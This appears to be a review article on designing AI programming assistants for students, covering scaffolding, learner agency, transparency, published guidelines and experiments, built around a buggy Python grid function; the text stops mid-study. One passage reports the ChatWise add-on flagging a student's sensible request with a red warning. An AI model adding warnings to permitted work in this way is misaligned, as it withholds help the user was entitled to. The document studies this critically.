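# Designing AI Programming Assistants for Learners: Transparency, Scaffolding and Learner Agency

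## What a coding assistant for learners is

An AI programming assistant is software that writes, explains or corrects code when a user asks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on huge amounts of text and code. Professional programmers use such assistants to finish work sooner. Students use the same tools, but they seldom need the finished program. A teacher assigns a function that tests whether a number is prime so that the student learns to write one alone, and an assistant that simply completes the exercise can defeat that purpose.

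Researchers have published many guidelines for assistants that would serve the teacher's aim. Most of the ideas behind these guidelines are older than the tools, and a few lines of broken code can illustrate them.

### A function with a missing check

Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, gave 132 students in an introductory Python course a faulty function to repair. It takes a 10×10 grid of numbers and the position of one cell, and it should add up every cell within two rows and two columns of that position, leaving out the cell itself. The researchers gave it the meaningless name `bar` so that a chatbot could not guess its purpose. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

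```python
def bar(values, row, col):
    total = 0
    rows = range(row - 2, row + 3)
    cols = range(col - 2, col + 3)
    for i in rows:
        for j in cols:
            if (i, j) != (row, col):
                total += values[i][j]
    return total
```

The function works in the middle of the grid. On a grid of ones, `bar(values, 5, 5)` visits a 5×5 block, skips the centre and correctly returns 24. It fails near the edges because the loops never check whether a row or column exists. For cell (8, 5), the outer loop runs from row 6 to row 10. Python numbers the ten rows from 0 to 9, so trying to read row 10 stops the program with an index error.

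Cell (0, 5) is worse because the function returns a wrong sum and Python prints no error. The loop starts at row −2, and Python counts negative indices back from the end of the list, so rows −2 and −1 are rows 8 and 9. The function therefore adds ten cells from the bottom of the grid and returns 24 instead of 14, which is three rows of five less the cell itself. Of the hundred cells, the function returns the correct sum for 36, crashes on 36 and returns a wrong number with no warning for 28.

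A student who follows the error message will probably add the test `i < 10 and j < 10`. This stops every crash but leaves 36 cells with a wrong sum, including eight that used to crash. The full fix, `0 <= i < 10 and 0 <= j < 10`, also checks the lower bounds.

### The tools a student meets

The most familiar tool is chat. A student pastes in the assignment and the broken function and gets back a repaired one, usually with an explanation. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) note in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* that language models now solve typical programming exercises with high accuracy, so for a first-year exercise the student doesn't need to add anything. Their test is to delete everything the student pasted and see whether any of the student's own thinking remains in the prompt. None remained in about 16% of the 962 prompts that 105 first-year students at the University of Sydney logged over ten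 weeks. The students reported their own prompts, though, and the course used a low-code platform, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary programming homework.

Inline completion predicts the next few lines as the student types in the code editor and shows them in grey. The student can accept them with one key. A student who types `if` in the inner loop of `bar` may see the whole boundary test before working out that the function needs one, whereas in chat the student has to ask first.

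Coding agents do the most on their own. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of their spread on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a given goal. Told to make the failing tests pass, an agent opens the file that holds `bar`, runs the tests, reads the error, edits the loop in the code and reruns the tests until they succeed. Agents can also handle much larger assignments. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a paper on physics teaching, describes agents that take a problem in plain language, write the simulation, run it, plot the results and revise their own work. It adds that physics education has no controlled studies yet of students who learn this way.

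*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) followed 18 pairs of students, most of them close to graduation, who had one week to build and publish an application of at least 100,000 lines. The course required them to use agents. Agents produced 76% of the commits (the saved steps in a project's history) and wrote 69% of the specifications, the documents that should have kept the students in charge of what the code was for. The median prompt was 15 words long. Most of the 33 students who answered a survey reported that they could neither explain the code to a colleague nor modify it without the agent. Only three teams reached the size target, and they did it with generated code that their applications never use. Such an unreasonable target encourages unnecessary code, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much more the students would have learned by writing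 the code themselves. It does show that a pair of students can now hand in a working application without understanding it.

Chatbots, completion tools and coding agents are general-purpose assistants, built to get work done, and they teach only if the user asks them to. A course assistant is set up for a particular course, usually with limits on what it will give away. The one in the Eastwood experiment was a chat panel beside a code editor. It ran on GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial model, with instructions to withhold complete solutions. Such an instruction, or a filter with the same purpose, is called a guardrail. In some versions the model also received the problem statement and the student's current code, so the student did not have to describe them. If a student asked about `bar`, the assistant might ask which rows the loop visits when `row` is 8.

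The underlying model could have written the repair immediately; only its instructions and the material sent with each message made it a course assistant. In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out that a general-purpose assistant handles a wide range of questions but may drift from what the course expects, while a course-specific one can draw on the assignment's requirements and the teacher's intended approach. Students can still use both kinds. In the Eastwood experiment, 20 of the 132 students reported using another chatbot, although the researchers had asked them to use the one provided.

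### Performance and learning

A student who hands in a working `bar` has performed well but may have learned nothing. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that last over time and carry over to new situations. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice or straight after it. In programming, the practical measure of learning is an unassisted test, which students take without AI, preferably some time later and on a problem they have not seen. For example, a student who learned from `bar` could write a function that blurs an image a month later and remember to handle the edges.

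Learning and performance don't always improve together. In 1930 the psychologists Tolman and Honzik left one group of rats to wander a maze for ten days without reward. The rats made as many errors as others that never got food. When food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there from the start, so they had been learning all along. Performance can also improve without much lasting learning, and this matters more for AI tools. Practising the same thing repeatedly usually improves results within the session, while spreading practice out usually does more for long-term retention. Soderstrom and Bjork conclude that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

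When an assistant fixes a student's errors, the student can lose useful practice. To repair `bar` alone, a student has to read the message, work out what value `i` had, recall how Python numbers a list and then think of the opposite edge. Each step exercises a skill needed for a later test. If a chatbot does these steps, the student can still get full marks on the assignment but misses the practice. Cognitive offloading, the use of any outside aid to reduce mental work, can also help. For example, a student who asks how to write a chained comparison in Python can give more attention to the boundary itself. The risk comes when the student hands over the thinking that the task is meant to exercise, so much depends on which step the student gives away. AI help can lower scores on later unassisted tests, though it does not do so in every experiment.

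Learners are poor judges of their own learning. Soderstrom and Bjork review studies in which people took their performance during practice as a sign of how much they were learning, and even preferred the conditions that taught them less. Praise from students, or their growing confidence, is therefore weak evidence that an assistant teaches. For example, in *Agentic Education*, Naboulsi (2026) piloted a curriculum in which the coding agent Claude Code teaches its own use, and the 27 participants reported greater confidence in all ten skill areas. That is useful to know about a training course, but it doesn't show what the participants could do afterwards.

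The `bar` exercise shows part of the gap. Of the 132 students, 128 finished all three of the experiment's exercises with every test passing. Immediately afterwards, Eastwood and colleagues showed the students the faulty function again and asked them to find the error and explain their solution. Only 57% of those who answered identified the bug and explained a correct fix, even though the students had just repaired it.

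### Scaffolding and the assistance dilemma

Scaffolding is the usual word for good help with tasks that learners could not manage alone. The term goes back to *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), a study of how a tutor helps young children put together a block tower. It meant help that lets a novice do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". The tutor takes over the parts of the task that are out of reach, and the child concentrates on the rest. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, stresses that Wood, Bruner and Ross wanted the child to come away understanding the task better and needing less help the next time, rather than just to finish the tower. In this respect the metaphor differs from the scaffolding on a building site.

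Wood and his co-authors listed six things a tutor does: win the child's interest, simplify the task, keep the child on the goal, point out the features that matter, keep frustration in check and demonstrate a solution. Most of these have an obvious counterpart for `bar`. An assistant could shrink the grid to 3×3 or point out the smallest value `i` takes, and either would leave the repair to the student.

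A later review, *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), condensed the idea into three characteristics. Support is contingent, meaning it fits what the learner can do at that moment. It fades as the learner improves, and responsibility for the task passes to the learner. By that standard, an assistant that gives the same complete answer in the first week and the twelfth helps the learner but does not scaffold.

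Wood and two colleagues ran the first experimental test of contingent help in 1978. They taught 32 three-year-olds, in groups of eight, to build a block puzzle, using five levels of help that ranged from vague to fully explicit. In one group, the instructor moved up or down one level after each piece, depending on how the child had just done. In the other groups, the help followed the child's performance less closely, and one group always got a full demonstration. The children who received contingent help did best when they later built the same puzzle alone. Stone cautions that the result is ambiguous because nobody had measured what the children could do beforehand.

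Even when help is fitted to the learner, designers must decide how much to give. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on Cognitive Tutors, a family of teaching programs that guide students through problems step by step, named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. The dilemma, which they regarded as a fundamental open problem, is how a learning environment should balance giving information or help against withholding it, so that students learn the most. Students who get too much help skip the practice, while those who get too little stall or practise a mistake.

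The two faults in `bar` show why no single setting is enough. At cell (8, 5), Python's error message gives the line that failed, so the student already has a first hint and the assistant can wait. At cell (0, 5) there is no error message, and a student who has never heard of negative indices could stare at the loop for an hour without suspecting anything. An assistant that held back there would be withholding the one fact the student cannot work out. Withholding help is also harder than it was in 2007, because a student who gets tired of hints can now ask a chatbot in another tab.

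### Learner agency

Withholding help also takes a decision away from the student. Learner agency is the learner's power to make meaningful decisions, and Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, divide it into three parts. Task agency is authority over the direction, order and progress of the work. Cognitive agency is authority over which reasoning to do oneself and which to delegate. Interaction agency is authority over when the assistant's help appears, how prominent and detailed it is, and how it adapts. They stress that the decisions must have consequences, so a menu of settings does not give learners agency if their choices don't affect what happens next.

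In one workshop, 18 graduate students used ChatGPT with ChatWise, an add-on that commented on their prompts and nudged them to reflect. One participant had already solved a programming problem and only wanted ChatGPT to fix a small formatting error, but ChatWise still showed a red warning. Although the add-on was meant to protect students' thinking, in this case it warned against a sensible decision to hand off work that no longer needed thought.

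The three parts can conflict. Suppose an assistant refuses to discuss the repair of `bar` until the student has predicted the result for cell (0, 5). This protects cognitive agency in one sense, because the student does the reasoning, but the assistant has dictated the next step and, if the student cannot dismiss the question, its own role as well. Fan and colleagues conclude that designers have to settle who decides what, not just add more agency. Workshop participants described their experiences and what they would like to see, but the workshop did not measure learning.

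### Transparency

Learners can make such decisions well only if they understand the assistant they are using. Transparency in a learner's assistant covers reasons, reliability, rules and records.

Reasons explain why the assistant suggested a particular piece of code. In the repaired `bar`, the `0 <= i` half of the test looks unnecessary to anyone who has seen only the crash, and a student who copies it without the reason is likely to leave it out next time.

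Reliability is how likely the suggestion is to be correct. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), an AI system graded students' plain-English explanations of code, and researchers told some of the students how accurate it was. They knew its accuracy because they had first tested it on real student answers, and they aimed to use only questions on which it scored above 80%. An assistant that answers open questions has no such accuracy score to show learners.

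The rules specify what the assistant withholds and who decides this. Ma and colleagues argue that everyone in a classroom needs to know what the assistant may do and who sets the level of help. Otherwise, a student who gets a question back instead of an answer cannot tell whether the assistant is withholding the answer to help them learn or the model is too weak to give one.

Records are the logs of what students asked, and the issue is who reads them and why. Educators surveyed by Ma and colleagues wanted this kind of oversight, but a student may hesitate to ask a basic question if the lecturer might see it. Shakiba and Chaffey addressed this by promising students that their AI journals would never lower a mark and could serve as proof of their own contribution, for example in a team dispute. Even when Pinto and colleagues required students to save every session with an agent, three of the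 18 teams saved none.

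## The published guidelines and what they are based on

University researchers wrote most of the published guidelines for programming assistants, typically after offering an assistant to a class and asking students and teachers what they thought of it. England's Department for Education has written rules for companies that sell AI products to schools and colleges, and these give much the same advice. None of these documents includes a measurement of whether students learn more when an assistant follows the advice.

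### Guidelines from university courses

Later guidelines draw heavily on CodeAid, a course assistant for the programming language C. It answers questions, explains code and marks faulty lines, but gives pseudo-code (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) instead of working code. Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues (2024) offered it for 12 weeks to a second-year class of about 700 students. The 372 who tried it asked 8,132 questions. Among the 300 who agreed to share their data, about half asked fewer than ten questions and one asked 333. The researchers classified 1,749 of the exchanges by hand, ran weekly surveys and interviewed 22 students. They then showed the results to eight programming teachers from six countries.

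In the CodeAid study, researchers judged 79% of the replies technically correct. The figure rose from 74% to 87% after they changed the model and the design in mid-semester. CodeAid did worst when students asked it to help fix their code. Only 63% of those replies were correct and 42% were helpful. Students rated this feature 2.67 out of 5 on average, against 4.17 for the one that explained code. They may have disliked getting advice about a repair without the repair itself, or the advice may have been wrong too often, but the study can't separate these two explanations.

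Kazemitabaar and colleagues drew four design considerations from this, one for each stage of asking for help. Before the student asks anything, the designer has to decide what the assistant will offer that a teaching assistant, a textbook or ChatGPT does not. The researchers suggest tying the assistant to the course's lecture notes and assignments. When the student writes a question, a form with separate boxes for the code and its intended behaviour makes them think about what they need, but a free text box is quicker. For the reply, the designer again faces the assistance dilemma of how direct to be.

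The last consideration is what happens after the reply. A student who gets code from ChatGPT can run it at once, whereas CodeAid's users often had to write a small test program to check its advice. Withholding code therefore makes the assistant's mistakes harder to catch. The researchers present the considerations as trade-offs and don't prescribe one setting, but they suggest, for example, that an assistant could reveal code as a last resort and then lock itself until the student has answered questions about the important lines.

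The course rules allowed CodeAid and forbade other AI tools for coursework. Of the 200 students who answered an anonymous survey after the grades were in, 57% had used ChatGPT (38% had also used CodeAid and 19% had not). One of the interviewed teachers said ChatGPT "was just a click away". Several wanted CodeAid to reveal a solution after repeated failures, partly to stop students from leaving it. Another disagreed because a human teaching assistant would not be allowed to do that either. Comparing how much students learn with CodeAid and with an unrestricted model might settle the question, but Kazemitabaar and colleagues left that for future work.

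Students at the University of Auckland seemed to want what the teachers wanted. In *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education*, Denny, MacNeil and colleagues (2024) had an introductory class use CodeHelp, an assistant that refuses to write code, on three tasks. One task was a C counterpart of `bar`, with the same missing check. Over 13 days, 813 of the 889 enrolled students sent CodeHelp 6,051 queries. Each student then described what would make such an assistant suitable for a programming course. "One key idea is that it shouldn't supply code," one wrote. Others asked for plain language, accurate answers, help at any hour and methods that the class had already covered.

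The researchers recommended that an assistant guide students through the steps but leave them to reach the solution, for instance by pointing to the part of the code that needs attention. They also recommended that it fit its replies to what the student already knows.

The 813 responses are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. The researchers grouped the answers into themes without counting them, so it is unclear how many students wanted solutions withheld. The question was about suitability for a course, which invites students to answer as a teacher would, and they wrote their replies as part of a graded lab. Denny and colleagues also note that in earlier interviews about human tutors, many students preferred direct answers as a deadline approached, and that students may admit this more readily in a conversation than in a questionnaire.

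Chat logs avoid that problem because they record what students asked for. In *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 248 students in a Japanese introductory Python course an unrestricted chatbot between 2023 and 2025 and logged 10,632 exchanges. They classified the thinking behind the student's prompt in a sample of 2,782 exchanges as planning (understanding the task and choosing an approach), monitoring (finding and fixing errors) or evaluating (explaining or improving code that already works). Most prompts were monitoring, and the chatbot answered 52% of these with exact solution code. Few students went through all three phases on one problem.

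The researchers want assistants to bring back the missing phases. With `bar`, such an assistant might first ask what the function should return for a corner cell. It could then have the student predict the values of `i` when `row` is 8 and, once the crash is gone, ask whether the top edge works too. However, the logs are weak evidence that students don't plan because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, they miss anything a student worked out on paper or with a friend. The team also didn't build the assistant they recommend, so its effect is unknown.

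PeteChat, a course assistant at Purdue University in the United States, has the longest list of principles and the thinnest evidence. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, give eight:

- offer hints and leave the solving to the student
- base replies on the course's own materials
- remind students of the rules on academic honesty
- save teaching assistants' time
- make the tool easy to start using and to read
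- let staff adjust it
- show sources and admit uncertainty
- help students plan their study time

Some of these guidelines serve staff at least as much as learners. For instance, students who want to contest a mark must first read an explanation of the deductions and put their objection in writing.

The list comes partly from 31 conversations with an early version of PeteChat that had no guardrails. Students asked outright for a solution in 10 of their 142 messages, tested the assistant's limits in 19 and reflected on their own understanding in two. The last figure means little because that version did nothing to encourage reflection. The list also draws on four sessions with two teaching assistants, an interface designer and a developer from the project's own team. The teaching assistants reported that ChatGPT was pushing homework scores above 95% while exam results fell. This is two people's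 impression, but it fits the gap between performance and learning. Li and colleagues state that they measured no learning outcomes and that the people who designed PeteChat overlap substantially with those who evaluated it.

### The English standards

The most specific rules are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards. The earlier version, *Generative AI* (2025), had no section on cognitive development. The department added one in January 2026, along with sections on emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

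The standards apply in England and mainly address the developers and suppliers of AI products for schools and colleges. A supplier is responsible for the whole product, even if another company made the underlying model. Schools can use the standards to judge what they buy. The standards are not written for universities, where the researchers above did their work, and they do not cover chatbots that pupils use at home on private accounts.

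The Department for Education expects a product that pupils use directly:

- to withhold final answers, full solutions and complete worked examples by default
- to start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually, which it calls progressive disclosure
- to ask the learner for something before explaining, such as a first step or an account of what they understand so far
- to show a full solution only after a genuine attempt
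- to create friction, or require a teacher's approval, before a learner can switch from coaching or testing to a mode where full solutions are easier to get
- to detect and report when learners hand their thinking over to the system

The ministry says exceptions should be rare and gives reviewing prior knowledge as an example. Its default of not providing complete worked examples is open to dispute, since beginners can learn from studying them.

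The last rule goes furthest. The ministry gives four examples of cognitive offloading: clicking a button that reveals a solution, pasting text into an answer box, choosing an option such as "complete this for me", and accepting an automatic completion that fills most or all of the answer. The product should report to teachers how often learners ask for this sort of help and how much of it they get. No rule deals specifically with programming, but the last example would cover the ordinary behaviour of a code editor. If one pupil worked out that `bar` needs a check at both ends and let the editor type the line, while another accepted the same suggestion without reading it, the two would look identical in the teacher's report.

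"Genuine attempt" raises a similar difficulty, because the ministry doesn't define it. A pupil can type a line of nonsense to get the solution, or think for twenty minutes without typing anything.

Under the rules, products should also avoid phrases such as "I think", which suggest a person, and should not flatter. CodeHelp's designers told the model to be positive and encouraging, and it ended one of its replies in Auckland with "Keep going, you're doing great!" This seems at odds with a ban on flattery, since the assistant knows almost nothing about how the student is doing.

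Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, traces many of the January changes to a consultation in which students discussed AI in education. The Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* gives the ministry's reasoning, which is that AI must support pupils' effort without replacing it, and "must encourage, not spoon feed". The guidelines' section on cognitive development cites no experiment. The ministry describes its rules there as a minimum and expects to revise them as research appears. This precaution is defensible when the users are children, but it means that a product can meet every rule and still teach badly.

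Unlike the university guidelines, the Department for Education asks developers to publish a plan for the product's effect on children's development, with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. If developers did this properly, they would produce some of the evidence that the standards now lack.

So far the standards are guidance. In November 2026, Lucas reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the government would run a certification scheme for educational technology and might make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Suppliers may still struggle to picture a product that complies. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined products and exchanges, which the university and the ministry will use to build a public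 guide to what the standards mean in practice.

### Where the guidelines agree

The table lists the main principles and the evidence offered for them. "Preference" means what people told researchers they wanted, and "Use in a course" means records of what students and an assistant did. An experiment would compare learners who got a certain kind of help with similar learners who did not.

| Principle | Who proposes it | Type of evidence |
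|---|---|---|
| Withhold complete solutions by default | Kazemitabaar and colleagues; Denny and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Department for Education | Preference, use in a course |
| Begin with hints and add detail in steps | Ma and colleagues (2026); Li and colleagues; Department for Education | Preference |
| Ask for an attempt or an explanation first | Ma and colleagues (2025); Li and colleagues; Department for Education | Preference, use in a course |
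| Prompt students to plan and reflect | Ma and colleagues (2025); Li and colleagues | Preference, use in a course |
| Keep to the course's materials and methods | Kazemitabaar and colleagues; Denny and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Preference, use in a course |
| Let the teacher set a maximum and the student choose within it | Ma and colleagues (2025); Ma and colleagues (2026) | Preference |
| Help students check replies | Kazemitabaar and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Preference, use in a course |
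| Report students' use to teachers | Ma and colleagues (2025); Department for Education | Preference |
| Put friction before a mode that gives full solutions | Department for Education | None cited |

The word "experiment" appears nowhere in the last column. Researchers have since run experiments on several of these principles, but the guidelines came first.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because the university authors are closely connected. Paul Denny co-wrote the CodeAid study and led the one in Auckland. The two papers by Ma and colleagues share most of their authors. That team adapted CodeAid's scheme for classifying replies for the 2025 paper and reused CodeAid's four considerations almost unchanged for the 2026 surveys. Li and colleagues list CodeAid and CodeHelp among the systems they learned from. If the CodeAid team framed the problem badly,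 most of the others probably repeated the mistake.

### Students, teachers and direct help

The clearest disagreement is between students and teachers. Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 50 educators and 90 students matching questions. Most were in the United States, and the rest were mainly in Japan and China. They were recruited through an online survey platform and by passing the link from person to person. Of the educators, 60% reported three years of teaching or less, and over half of the students had programmed for no more than six months.

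Educators and students hardly differed on how students should ask for help. About half of each group (47% of educators and 52% of students) thought a structured form was the better aid to thinking, and the rest preferred free text. Similarly, 54% of educators and 49% of students wanted the assistant to collect the course context automatically, and the rest wanted students to supply it. With samples this small, chance could produce a gap of up to about 17 percentage points between the groups, so these differences don't show that the groups disagree.

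The gap between students and educators on direct help is too large to dismiss that way. Direct help means the solution or the fix itself, while indirect help means hints, plans or questions that leave the student to write the code. Direct help was the preference of 68% of students, compared with 38% of educators.

This doesn't mean that two thirds of students want the assistant to do their homework. Students and educators both ranked code generation as the kind of question with the least value for learning. When asked how far an assistant should be allowed to go, students most often chose a step-by-step plan, and next most often example code. More students than educators would allow complete runnable code, but more students than educators also wanted only hints, or no AI at all. Both groups gave low ratings to pseudo-code, CodeAid's main substitute for code, and to Socratic questions, which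 guide a student by asking instead of telling.

Students who are stuck seem to want help they can act on, and many guidelines seem to recommend something vaguer. A student whose `bar` crashes at cell (8, 5) can act on "row 10 does not exist, so look at where the loop ends". "What do you notice about your loop?" helps that student very little, though both replies withhold the repair.

The two groups agreed again on who should control the level of help. The most popular arrangement in each was for the teacher to set a maximum and for students to choose freely below it. Very few people in either group wanted the system to decide alone. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend that an assistant start with indirect help and move towards code only while the student remains blocked. This is close to the English rule on progressive disclosure, though they reached it as a compromise between the two groups'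 wishes.

### What a preference survey can and cannot establish

Surveys can show designers what people will put up with, which matters because students who dislike the course assistant can switch to a general-purpose one, as many CodeAid users did. Surveys can also reveal conflicts before a tool reaches a class, such as the split over direct help. On some questions, people's views are the best evidence there is. For example, no test score would show whether students hold back questions that a lecturer might read.

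Students' and teachers' preferences don't prove that an assistant teaches. Learners tend to mistake smooth practice for learning, as Soderstrom and Bjork found, so the students who prefer direct help could be the ones it harms. A teacher who favours hints is predicting, perhaps correctly, that they help students learn, but that prediction still has to be tested.

Educators' answers also depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. Ma and colleagues surveyed eleven educators in Japan and China for their 2025 paper, and all eleven preferred indirect help, compared with 62% of the fifty educators in the 2026 survey. The eleven ranked Socratic questions among the most helpful forms of support and fill-in-the-blank code last, while the fifty liked fill-in-the-blank code and had little enthusiasm for Socratic questions. The two samples may overlap, because both papers quote the same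 remark by an educator, that "asking AI effectively is also an important skill".

Some of the disagreement is about what a programming course is for. *Generative AI in Programming Education*, by Craig, Denny and colleagues, reports on a seminar of 42 specialists held in Germany in the summer of 2025. One working group of 16, including Michelle Craig, who had helped to write the CodeAid guidelines, proposed letting AI write the tedious lower-level code under human guidance so that students can concentrate on problem solving, design and the quality of the result. A second group worried that novices may need the struggle that AI removes, and called for rigorous studies of what students gain and lose. Under the first group's proposal, an assistant could write both loops of `bar`, provided the student decides what the function should do at the edge of the grid and checks that it does so.

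## Deciding which work the learner must do

Before choosing hints or guardrails, a designer has to decide what a student should be able to do at the end of the programming course, a question that divided the seminar in Germany. A hint that is harmless in one course can give away the whole lesson in another. The first design step is therefore to list what the student must be able to do unaided, and the assistant can take over the rest.

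### Drawing the line

Each item on the list should be something a teacher could check in an unassisted test. "Can predict what Python does with an index outside the list" works because a teacher can show students a line of code and ask what it does, whereas "understands lists" is too vague to test.

The designer then breaks an exercise into the steps a student goes through and marks every step that practises an item on the list. The student does the marked steps, perhaps with help, and the assistant can simply do the others. The result depends on the course as much as on the exercise. For `bar`, a designer might divide the work like this:

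| Step | In a unit on lists and indices | In a later course on image processing |
|---|---|---|
| Work out from the crash which row does not exist | Student | Assistant |
| Explain why row −2 causes no crash | Student | Student, with a reminder if needed |
| Write `0 <= i < 10 and 0 <= j < 10` | Student, with help on the syntax | Assistant |
| Decide what a blur should do at the edge of an image | Not part of the exercise | Student |
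| Check the corner cells | Student | Student |

A student learning to write image filters has little reason to type the boundary test by hand, but for a student learning about indices, writing that test is almost the whole point of the exercise. Students in both courses still need to check the corner cells, because that is how they find errors in the assistant's code.

*Knowledge Markers* (Mayr, 2026) offers a simple way to write such aims into a course. Each unit carries one letter for its main purpose: A (application) for writing code that works, S (structure) for the concepts that explain why a program behaves as it does, and P (procedure) for the methods of planning, debugging and checking. The letter goes in the heading of the smallest unit a class works through. In Mayr's example chapter on functions, explaining how a function receives its values is S, writing a function from a specification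 is A, and testing it on edge cases is P. `bar` would belong in a P unit if the aim is systematic debugging and in an S unit if the aim is to understand indices.

Before adapting an existing open course for first-semester engineering students in Munich, Mayr labelled twelve of its chapters S, ten A and only one P, although the module handbook's goals included assessing and extending programs, which takes procedure as well as application. In the main part of the new course, 54 of the 172 labelled pages are P. Mayr did not measure whether students learned more, and the labels rest on one teacher's judgement, but they did show a mismatch between the course's stated goals and its content.

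Students still need to practise the work marked A rather than leave it all to the AI. Mayr regards code production as the easiest part to automate, and structure and procedure as harder to hand over without losing competence. But a student who has never written a loop needs to write some, and A units still take up more pages than any other kind in the main part of the new course.

Mayr's course materials also include a prompt that tells a chatbot not to provide finished code. Students can use it to ask which boundary conditions to clarify and how to test the program on edge cases. For `bar`, answering those two questions is most of the exercise. A student who used the prompt in a P unit would type the code, but the chatbot would work out the boundary conditions and tests.

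Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, doubts that novices can decide for themselves which work to hand to an assistant. Experts can hand over incidental effort, such as remembering syntax, and still do the thinking, but novices cannot yet separate syntax from logic. A student who has never encountered negative indices may well mistake `0 <= i` for a detail of syntax and let the assistant fill it in. The teacher or designer therefore has to make this decision at first.

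### Programming with unrestricted help

Most experiments have not specified which work learners must do themselves. They give some learners an assistant to use as they like and compare them with learners who have none. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of this general kind from programming education, with 1,069 learners from middle school to university. On average, the learners who had used AI did slightly better in the exam, by 0.14 of a standard deviation (SD) (g = 0.14). The 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the data are consistent with anything from a small harm to a sizeable benefit.

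That average combines two kinds of exam. In seven of the studies, students took the exam without AI, and the estimated effect was −0.06 (interval −0.36 to 0.24). In the other three, the AI group could use AI during the exam, and the effect was 0.76 (0.24 to 1.28). An exam taken with AI measures performance, so the 0.76 is not evidence that those students learned more, and the 0.14 average is not an estimate of the effect on learning. The −0.06 does not prove that AI is harmless either, because its interval is wide, six of the ten studies did not randomise, and many let students decide how much to use the tool.

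For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 Python programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library for running several jobs at overlapping times, and each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

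The programmers who used the AI assistant scored about 50% on the quiz, and those without it scored about 67% (an effect size of 0.74 SD). The raw difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the conclusion is the same. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, and Shen and Tamkin plausibly suggest that this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Both groups took the quiz immediately afterward, so the experiment does not show how much either group remembered later.

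Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI into six patterns of use.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
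| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let AI write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI debug or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in the top three rows did about as well as the group without AI, or better. Two of those three patterns involved AI-written code, so an assistant can write code without preventing learning, provided the learner still works out why the code is right. However, the groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own patterns. The four who kept asking the AI to debug may have understood least to begin with, and curious people probably ask more follow-up questions with or without a chatbot.

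In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's study, people without AI lost time on Python details unrelated to Trio, such as formatting strings. The researchers did not want to measure that knowledge, so they added hints on those details to the tasks in the main study.

Students near the start of a degree showed a similar gap. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) analysed 55 computer science students who wrote three short functions in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the Google group 69%. But on ten questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference arose while they were working.

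For one question, students had to write down any line of the code they had just submitted. In the Google group, 85% remembered one accurately, compared with 48% in the ChatGPT group. After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Poor recall of one's own code is worrying, but the experiment did not test whether students could write a new function unaided.

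One participant tried to set limits on ChatGPT's help alone, by asking it for questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second of the three tasks. Asking an ordinary chatbot for hints was evidently not enough to make it work as a tutor.

### Switching the AI off

Sankaranarayanan's experiment comes closest to a student handing over work to a coding agent and then having to maintain the result. In it, 78 novices, a mixture of undergraduates and recent graduates of coding courses, had 90 minutes to build a small web application for choosing university courses. They used React, a library for building web pages that was new to them. One group worked by hand from the documentation. The other two used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant that could insert generated code into the file at the press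 of a button.

For one of the two Cursor groups, that button stayed locked until the student had explained how the code worked. A second AI model graded the explanation from 1 to 5 and released the code at 3 or above. Below that, it replied with guiding questions. Students needed 2.4 attempts on average, and most rejected explanations only repeated the prompt or the variable names.

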